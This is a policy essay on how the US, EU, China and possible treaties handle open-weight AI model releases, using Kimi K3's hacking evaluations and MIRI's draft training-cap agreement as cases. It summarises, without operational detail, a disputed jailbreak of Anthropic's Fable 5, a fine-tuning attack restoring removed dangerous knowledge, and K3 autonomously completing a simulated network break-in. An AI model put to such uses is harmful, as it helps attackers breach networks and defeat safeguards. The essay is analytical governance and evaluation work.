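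A developer can repair a closed model when someone discovers a danger that the review missed. For an open-weight model that has already spread, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures outside the model, such as fixing the software that it attacks. Even careful reviewers would eventually miss a danger. If each approval had an independent 2% chance of missing a serious danger, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of 30 approvals missed one.

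Reviewers could allow for gains from later training by adding a margin to a model's score. They could measure how much earlier open-weight models gained this way and assume that the next one will gain as much. Based on GLM-5.2, the margin on ExploitBench would be 30 points. If officials had applied that margin in June, they would have judged GLM-5.2 as if it were already GLM-5.3. They might then have blocked GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used a few weeks later to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models.

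## Which governments review models before release, and which models escape

The United States, the European Union and China have no general rule requiring developers to get official approval before publishing a model's weights. All three have ways of examining new models, but they designed these reviews mainly for services that companies run for customers. In June 2026 the American government forced two closed-weight models off the market for nearly three weeks. In July it could test Moonshot's K3 but could not stop the company from publishing it.

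### The American order and its framework

The American review is based on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

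That timetable suits a closed-weight model, which a company can offer first to officials, then to partners and finally to everyone. Uploading a model's weights makes them available to all three groups at once, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to add the earlier stages before uploading.

The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit a nearly final version of the model, keep it in high-security storage and log everyone who uses it. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so these details come from people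 whom officials briefed.

Reports differ on which models the US review excludes. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might need a review later if their capabilities jumped. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the industry they were considering extending the review to open models. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

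One reason for the exclusion is that a voluntary scheme has little influence over foreign developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the US government, and that matters much less to Moonshot or Alibaba.

That does not explain why the framework also leaves out American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, against proposed export controls on Chinese open models. He thinks they won more than they needed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

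The framework could cover closed models like Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but Muse Spark 1.2 would fall outside it because Meta plans to publish the weights. Meta could therefore release the newer model without the review, even though it could not repair the model afterward.

MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to undergo a safety review before entering the American market. He thinks this would also give Washington something to bargain with in talks with China. The requirement would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since the company sells access to its models as well as giving away weights, but a developer with no American customers could ignore it.

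A voluntary review has gaps even for closed models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

### The letter of 12 June

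Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to do what the order had said it would not authorise. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company, which had 90 minutes to comply according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), switched both models off for everyone.

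The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known weaknesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

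*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the government's account, given by David Sacks, and Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He thought it could make a cyber weapon work. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Defenders also ask models to find and fix flaws, so experts could disagree about whether the same demonstration showed an attack or maintenance.

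The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company immediately. Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

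Officials could argue instead that the model's dangerous answers are controlled technology. To justify cutting off all foreign use, they would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Regulators have not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. A treaty that listed only weights would have the same gap unless its drafters specified whether running a listed model for a foreign customer counts as transferring it.

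On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a small group of vetted users access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned from 1 July. Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, but Legion, a legal-technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners when the model launched on 26 June. Officials approved a broad release on 8 July. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only".

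That seems right for the few American companies with the strongest closed models, since they have seen what can happen to a company that resists. But it is a licence with no published standard, no deadline for decisions and no clear route to a court. American judges look for these protections in a licence to publish.

### Tighter control for hosted models than for downloads

To limit the harm from Fable, Anthropic ran filters in front of the model, watched for attacks and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any attacks. When the government objected, Anthropic shut the model down the same evening. A developer can do none of this once it has published a model's weights. Yet officials put the tighter control on hosted models, which needed it less than open-weight models did.

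The Commerce Department acted mainly because it could write to a company that was able to comply. A similar letter about a model already on Hugging Face would have had little legal basis, because export rules exempt published weights, and it would have had no practical effect on existing copies.

The difference in treatment was easier to defend in June than later. Fable and Mythos were much better at hacking than any open-weight model of the time, so it made some sense to worry about them first. On 4 November, less than five months after the letter, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of the UK institute's simulated networks. The American framework did not apply to that release.

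Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion of open-weight models could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. It could also tempt American developers to publish their weights, because a company whose new model might count as "state-of-the-art" could then avoid a month of review and probably the risk of a letter like Anthropic's. The leading companies earn too much from closed models to do this often, but a company further behind has less revenue to lose.

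### The European Union

European law imposes its main safety duties on both open and closed models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two of these requirements.

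That exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the starting threshold in the American export rule. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

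Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidance, the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, so it cannot ban commercial use or require a separate agreement from users above a certain size. Meta's Llama licences therefore do not qualify, and K3's probably does not either, because it sets special terms for large hosting businesses.

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be months before training ends. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for planned open releases, because compliance is harder to secure after release. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice submit a safety report by the time they release the model,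 so officials may not start reading it until release day.

The code also contains a version of the capability floor. Signatories need not protect a closed model against theft if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The code compares models by capability, whereas the American export rule compares them by the number of training operations.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a closed-weight model could end all use of it in Europe within hours.

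Once people have downloaded the weights, the order would mainly affect the developer's own page and European companies that use the model. The Act defines a recall of a finished AI system as a measure "aiming to" get it back or stop its use. If the Commission read "recall" the same way for models, a developer could comply by making a sincere attempt, and the downloaded copies would remain.

Collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no European business would also be difficult. Some developers, such as Tencent, try to avoid the law by excluding the EU in their licence. The Commission's guidance then treats a European company that builds the model into a product as the model's developer. Officials can hold that company responsible, but it may be a small company that had no part in the training and can't test the model properly.

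### China

China also wrote its rules for services. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. It is therefore unclear whether a company needs approval to upload weights for foreigners to download.

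Most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so officials usually know something about a model before the company publishes it. Webster describes Chinese regulation of hosted services as unusually well developed, above all for political censorship and monitoring. But officials look mainly for dangers other than hacking, so a model could do well in their assessment and still be good at breaking into networks.

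Chinese official statements support both openness and control. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which many observers took as a promise to keep releasing weights. Webster notes that Xi then turned to keeping AI secure and controllable, and closed the speech by calling for better safeguards against losing control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* likewise finds the term vague enough for Beijing to rule out open models later.

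Webster concluded in August that the government was giving equal weight to development and security and had not yet decided how to balance them. He has no doubt that it could stop a release, by law or by other means, so he infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. He is probably right, although officials would also have allowed the releases if they had never looked closely at the models' hacking capabilities.

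He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because anyone who used a model to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through a heavily monitored internet. Cyberattacks on China are a more likely reason, but the country was already vulnerable to skilled foreign spies, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might have more effect. Even then, Beijing could order developers to cut dangerous material from the training data and let the releases continue.

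Because Chinese developers trail American companies, Chinese officials can also watch what happens when the Americans encounter a new danger first, and stop the next open release at home. This works only if the danger becomes apparent before Chinese developers catch up, and if officials act before one of them uploads a comparable model.

Webster asked what Beijing would do about an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. K3.1 Pro came close to Mythos in November, at least in hacking, and Moonshot published it on schedule. Beijing seems either not to have set a level of hacking ability at which it would step in yet, or to have set one higher than K3.1 Pro's.

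Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules. In May 2026, at a meeting held by China's highest court, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a scheme similar to the tiered system that Cheung and Wang expect, with security reviews for frontier models. Chen would also put export controls on frontier technology.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make the ingredients of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the computer-weakness criterion would cover nearly every strong coding model, including K3 and GLM-5.3, so a workable list would need to set a minimum level of skill.

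The draft export controls have come closest to a rule. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 21 July that the Commerce Ministry was still consulting developers about them. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at such consultations also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that continued state support for open weights was not guaranteed.

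Britain's AI Security Institute tests more models in public than most governments do, but it is not a regulator and can't block a release.

| Government | Closed-weight models | Open-weight models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Left out of the review | Used export law against two closed models |
| European Union | Safety duties above 10^25 operations | Same duties | Can order a withdrawal, but no approval needed first |
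| China | Assessment of many public services | Assessed mainly when a company also runs a service | Could stop a release; export controls in draft |
| United Kingdom | Tests by its institute | Tests by its institute | None |

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, began selling access the same day and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes therefore had 11 days to test the model while only Moonshot had the weights.

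The institutes tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's K3 together and published the results on 23 July. CAISI calls the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It scores how far a model gets towards "arbitrary code execution", the point at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the British institute had also used to test GLM-5.2.

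| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the rest come from CAISI. K3 was clearly the best open-weight model at these tasks, but clearly behind the best closed ones. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from these models than the scores suggest.

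K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, which matters more for a decision about release than the averages do. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. TechInformed cautions that one success is weak evidence of how reliably K3 could break into a real company. But someone with the weights can try again, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed.

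K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The institutes learned this from the hosted version, to which Moonshot could still have added filters.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. If Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, as the White House alleged, those answers would have contained little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The theory fits the scores, but nobody has tested it.

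Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early according to Cheung and Wang. The institutes had measured the model in time, but neither had any authority over a company in Beijing. Only the Chinese government could have stopped the release, and it either chose not to or never considered it. American threats of sanctions in the preceding days did not change the company's plans.

Even with that authority, officials would have had no agreed standard for using it. The assessment compares K3 with other models but makes no recommendation about whether to publish it. K3 looked fairly harmless beside the strongest American models, but compared with GLM-5.2, it raised the capability anyone could download by eight points on ExploitBench and six steps in the network attack. A rule against releasing any model that could complete a full attack would have blocked K3 because of a single run.

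Eight days after the release, the White House showed companies the framework that excluded open models. The British institute had planned to test K3 again once it had the weights. The two institutes updated their joint page on 12 August.

They could publish scores before the release only because Moonshot chose to sell access first. Moonshot left a similar gap of 12 days for K3.1 Pro. If it had uploaded K3's weights on 16 July, the first official results would have come out a week too late to inform a decision about them.

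## How a treaty could treat weights before and after release

British and American officials could test K3 before its release but could not delay the release. A treaty could give officials that power, or make it less necessary by limiting what developers may train. Possible treaties differ most in how they treat models that are already public and releases that break the rules.

### Four designs

An exempting list works like the American export rule of 2025. Members may not transfer listed weights, but a model comes off the list once someone publishes it or an equally strong one. A release ban also lists weights, and forbids anyone to publish them without permission. A review treaty replaces the list with a requirement that developers must notify officials before publishing a strong model and wait while they test it. A training cap limits the number of computing operations used in training,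 so it takes effect before there are weights to list or release.

K3.1 Pro is a public model, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a closed model with similar hacking skills. Rowan is an imaginary closed model much stronger than either. In a treaty about hacking, an exempting list covers only Rowan. A release ban covers Rowan and could cover Mythos 5, though with less benefit. A review treaty affects neither closed model until its owner wants to publish it. A training cap doesn't restrict the existing weights of any of the three, but it stops anyone from training Rowan's successor.

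| Design | Models already public | Release in breach | Leak a state denies | Release from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting list | Exempt | Model leaves the list | Model leaves the list | Equal and weaker closed models leave the list |
| Release ban | Exempt, unless drafters list them too | Developer faces penalties | Breach only if members must secure weights | Members stay bound |
| Review treaty | Exempt, but new versions may need review | Developer faces penalties; late tests can warn defenders | Breach only if members must secure weights | Reviewers can take it into account |
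| Training cap | Anyone may run them; large further training is illegal | Breach lies in the training, not the release | Fewer dangerous files to leak | Chip controls slow outsiders |

A release ban or a review treaty also has to specify who can permit a release. If each government decides for its own developers, China can approve the next Kimi model over American objections. If a joint body decides by consensus, Washington and Beijing can each veto the other's commercial releases, perhaps just to hold back a competitor. One compromise would leave the decision with the home government but require it to share the test results with other members some weeks before release. That government could still go ahead despite objections, but the others would have time to warn their hospitals and software companies.

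### What the MIRI draft does about weights

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published the detailed text of an agreement to cap AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles are meant mainly to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and less to stop criminals from misusing weaker models.

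The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. The cap would rule out new models on that scale.

To make the limits enforceable, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24.

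Under a separate rule for models that exist when the agreement takes effect, any further training counts as "post-training" and is capped at 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues explain that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, but can stop large modifications. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations.

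MIRI's lower cap would make it harder for a company to turn K3.1 Pro into a much stronger model. The American export rule would have allowed at least 250 times as much private training on a published model. But MIRI's cap would hardly affect someone who wanted to restore dangerous knowledge to a model. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens. This took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/800 of the level at which the draft requires even a report.

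None of the fifteen articles restricts the publication of weights as such. Article VIII forbids members from sharing banned research, including by publishing or teaching it, but it covers methods of training AI and making chips, not finished models. A company that had trained a closed model before the agreement could apparently publish it afterwards. Another member might object under Article I, which bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but that article doesn't mention releases. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to start work now on standards for open weights, though only in connection with weapons of mass destruction.

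The omission made more sense when the drafters wrote the text. They judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that limits on training would not be enough if somebody had already trained a model that could cause catastrophe when run. Developers have since released several much stronger models, including K3.1 Pro. Anyone adapting the text now would have to make that judgement again, and could at least add a clause against publishing older closed models.

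*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and rule for existing models as MIRI's version, and a similar ban on publishing restricted research. They differ mainly in who decides. MIRI's Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. The book's version has a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which decides most questions by majority.

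### Models already public

A release ban could list K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, and make it illegal to hold a copy. That would make many ordinary users offenders, while anyone willing to break the law could keep the model. Drafters would probably do better to exempt existing models and control what developers make from them.

A treaty would need to define when a modified model counts as a new one. If every fine-tuned copy of K3.1 Pro counts as new, a hobbyist who teaches it Welsh needs permission to share the result. If none does, Moonshot can train the model much further and publish the result as an update. Such updates are feasible, since Z.AI turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months by further training alone. A limit on the computing operations used in further training, like MIRI's, would exempt the hobbyist but cover the company. It would miss anyone who adds a dangerous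 skill with little computation, so a review treaty could also require notice when an update raises a model's scores in hacking or biology.

Any cut-off date for releases gives developers a reason to publish weights before it and governments a reason to collect them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which discusses countries that depend on foreign AI, favours keeping lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them over relying on continued access to a download site. Once many ministries have done so, a treaty that listed public models would require its members to delete their archives, and no inspector could confirm that they had. Negotiators could reduce the rush by asking the main developers' governments to hold back new releases above an agreed level during the talks, but a government that doubted the talks would succeed would have little reason to agree.

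### Releases in breach

Suppose Rowan's developer, in a member state, uploads the weights without permission. If the list exempts published weights, this may not be a breach, because publication ends the control. If the treaty bans release, the developer has broken the law, but the drafters still have to decide whether Rowan stays on the list. Keeping it listed would mean that everyone who downloads it commits an offence, while removing it would give the developer what it wanted.

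The treaty could still require hosting sites, cloud companies and firms that build products to refuse Rowan, while penalizing private holders only if they use it to do harm. If the treaty also removes closed models from the list once an equally capable model is public, it could make an exception for the offending developer and keep its other models on the list. This would depart from the logic of the capability floor, but the developer would no longer benefit from breaking the rule.

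A review treaty has the same problem with the file, but officials could still test Rowan after the upload and tell software companies which weaknesses it is good at finding.

A training cap gives inspectors a chance to act before the weights exist. Under the dispute process in MIRI's draft, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is far too slow for an upload, because copies can spread within hours. It can also be too slow for training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches the 10^24 cap in under three hours. A run of 10^26 operations would take it about 12 days, which leaves time for a complaint but not for a long argument. The draft therefore depends much more on continuous monitoring of the chips than on complaints.

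If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage or bomb data centres. None of these measures would remove Rowan from other people's disks. Giving up hardware is probably the most suitable penalty, because it limits what the offender can train next. But the council in MIRI's draft acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, and the draft would be easier to enforce against everyone else.

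### A leak the state denies

A government might also secretly leak weights on BitTorrent and blame hackers. Other members would find it hard to prove that the government was responsible, just as it was hard to prove responsibility for a nerve agent attack in 2018.

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was reportedly a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had allegedly developed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) quotes Britain's statement to the chemical weapons body that Russia was probably implicated, "whether by failure to control its own materials or by design". Russia rejected the accusation. Independent laboratories confirmed which chemical it was, but not who had used it.

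If the developer let investigators compare a leaked file with its own copy, they could quickly confirm a match. They would then know whose model it was, but not whether an employee, a foreign spy or the government had posted it.

Britain's wording suggests a way to avoid the question of intent. A treaty could require members to keep listed weights secure, so that a member would be in breach if its developer lost them, whoever took them. The penalty could depend on whether the developer had met an agreed security standard and whether the government opened the access records to inspectors. Otherwise, a rival could steal a company's weights and publish them, and the company's country would be punished.

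A control list that exempts published weights is the worst design for dealing with leaks. If leaked weights count as published, a government can end a control by secretly arranging a leak. A treaty that requires review before release must also require developers to secure their weights, since a thief won't notify the reviewers. A cap on training leaves fewer dangerous weights to steal, but no article of MIRI's draft requires developers to protect the models they already have.

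Both drafts also require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council approves a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. MIRI's draft requires the council to approve by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The book's draft requires only a majority of the 15 members. Both drafts also offer asylum to whistleblowers. A company insider may be the most likely person to know how a leak happened, but the protection, as written, covers violations of the agreement and activities that seriously risk human extinction. It would have to cover leaks explicitly.

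### Releases from outside the treaty

A treaty without China would leave out the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American releases would push the world towards Chinese models, which already account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. This is a good objection to an American ban or to a treaty that China refuses to join, but a much weaker one to a treaty that binds both countries.

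Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years. That would give a release ban far more time to work than the lag of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking. The estimate of a couple of years is probably too long now, because an outsider with enough chips can train K3.1 Pro further, which is much easier than catching up from the beginning.

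If a developer outside the treaty publishes a strong model, a list that exempts published weights automatically stops covering it. A release ban would still apply to members, and could prevent a member's developer from publishing a model no better than one its customers can already get from abroad. The drafters could solve this by telling officials to approve any release if a model published outside the treaty is already at least as dangerous in every listed respect, and reviewers could apply the same test.

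MIRI's training cap would instead restrict outsiders' access to hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, but members could cut off that access too, along with API access to models. The rule gives countries a strong reason to join. It would work slowly against a country that already had a large stock of chips, and would do little about existing weights.

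The draft also allows sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against outsiders trying to build superintelligence, and it describes such strikes as self-defence. But a treaty can't bind a country that never agreed to it, and bombing a data centre over a future model would be hard to justify as self-defence. A strike over the release of a good hacking model would be even harder to justify. A member that leaves has to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but it keeps its weights and could publish them the day after it leaves.

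### Whether a list could keep up

The Salisbury attack led to the first changes to the chemical schedules since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The process shows how long a treaty body can take to update a list even when most members want the change.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose new entries | 0 |
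| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council approves them | 3 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 6 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference of all members adopts them | 13 |
| 10 December 2019 | Formal notice starts a 180-day wait | 14 |
| 7 June 2020 | New entries take effect | 20 |

Kelle gives 20 June for the last step, but OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June, which is exactly 180 days after the notice. The process ended nearly 20 months after the formal proposal and 27 months after the attack.

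If a treaty on weights had used the same procedure and a member had proposed listing Mythos 5 when it came out in June 2026, the entry would have taken effect around February 2028, assuming the process took as long as it did for Novichok agents. Moonshot published the comparable K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so the listing would have been about 15 months late.

Russia's objection caused much of the delay, but the process would have been too slow even without it. After the Council approves a change, members have 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days after formal notice. Those two waits alone take about nine months, which is longer than the lag in hacking ability. A list run this way could keep up only if the lag were closer to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues gave for developers outside the United States and China.

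Politics could further delay additions to a list of weights. Russia, which Britain had accused, proposed five entries of its own. The Council rejected them in February 2019, largely because the organisation's staff judged that one didn't qualify. Members eventually adopted a modified version together with the Western proposal. Most of the models on a list of weights would come from the United States or China, so the countries with the most to lose from each entry would also have the most influence over it.

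The delay was tolerable because the chemical convention's general ban, which depends on what a chemical is intended for, already covered the attack on the Skripals. The new entries mainly added duties to declare the chemicals and admit inspectors. The general ban mattered again in August 2020, two months after the entries took effect, when somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Kelle takes the wider episode as evidence that lists have limits, and recommends that members reaffirm the general ban.

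A treaty on weights could copy this structure, with a general duty and a list used only to decide which models inspectors should look at first. But the duty couldn't depend on purpose, because a company that publishes a model to win customers has no hostile intent, even if the model turns out to be excellent at designing pathogens. It would have to forbid publishing any model above a stated level of ability in a named field, and somebody would have to test each model against that level.

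The drafters could also let officials list a model first and debate it later. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The same rule for weights would preserve nearly all of the lag, but it would create a risk that doesn't exist for training limits. If the council failed to agree by day 30, the developer could publish the weights the next day, and no later vote would undo the release. An emergency listing of weights should therefore last until the council votes to end it, and the developer should have a right of appeal.

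A training cap doesn't need to name models, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If changing the cap took 20 months, as the Novichok entries did, training would become about six times as efficient in that time, so the new cap would already be too high by that factor when it took effect. This is one reason they also want to ban research into better training methods.

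### Countries without large data centres

Every limit on release favours countries that can train their own models. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, details this objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing power, and China has about 15%.

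A country with almost none of this hardware can't train a leading model. It can rent access from a foreign company, which means sending its data abroad, or download a smaller open-weight model and adapt it to its own language and laws. If a treaty removes the open-weight option, Gomes expects users to turn to foreign cloud companies, informal channels and suppliers that regulators can't see. The restriction could then reduce oversight without reducing risk by much.

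The evidence for that last step is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The smuggling involved hardware, and the survey mostly concerns office workers who prefer a popular chatbot, so neither shows what a health ministry would do if the next Kimi model stayed closed. The claim about dependence is much stronger because it follows from who owns the chips.

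How much a country would lose depends on which models the treaty covers. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that users valued control over their data, stable operation and predictable costs. It also cites earlier work showing that even the most open models can require a data centre's computing power. A country that can't run K3 would lose little directly if K4 stayed closed, but it would lose more if the treaty also stopped others from making small versions of K4. Tse and colleagues would limit special controls to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening the rest. A treaty with that scope could still allow small derived models after a review.

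MIRI's draft is much harder on these countries. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese model with slightly more than 10^22 operations, which would take 16 H100s about a week, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. The two countries with the most computing power would decide what everyone else could train. The draft's technical body can authorise exceptions for safe uses such as medicine, but either country can veto them. The book's 15-member council would be fairer, though probably slower.

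The usual reply is that people can use a model without having its weights. A treaty could require developers to sell hosted access to every member at a low price and let customers fine-tune models on the developers' servers. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where officials can audit it.

Hosted access is only as reliable as the host and its government, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* treats open weights as insurance against such a cut-off, and warns that the insurance weakens if the country that supplies the closed models also starts to regulate which open ones its allies may use. The treaty therefore needs to promise access and forbid members from cutting each other off except for proven misuse. That promise would be more convincing if the model also ran in jointly inspected data centres outside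 the United States and China, although each extra site would add a copy that somebody could steal. Gomes suggests giving regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, a role in checking governed chips, and they could also help to inspect these data centres.

Gomes would rather keep weights open and put the controls in the chips. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority. Older chips would keep working without these features for years, and small models don't need AI chips at all. A third rule would tie models on roughly the scale of the current frontier to approved machines so that nobody could copy them without authorisation. That seems hard to reconcile with publishing their weights, so in practice Gomes may be defending open release for most models and something close to a release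 ban for the strongest.

### What governments have agreed so far

No government has yet committed to any of these designs. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this point. None of these reported terms concerns model weights, so each country remains free to let its developers publish any weights they like.

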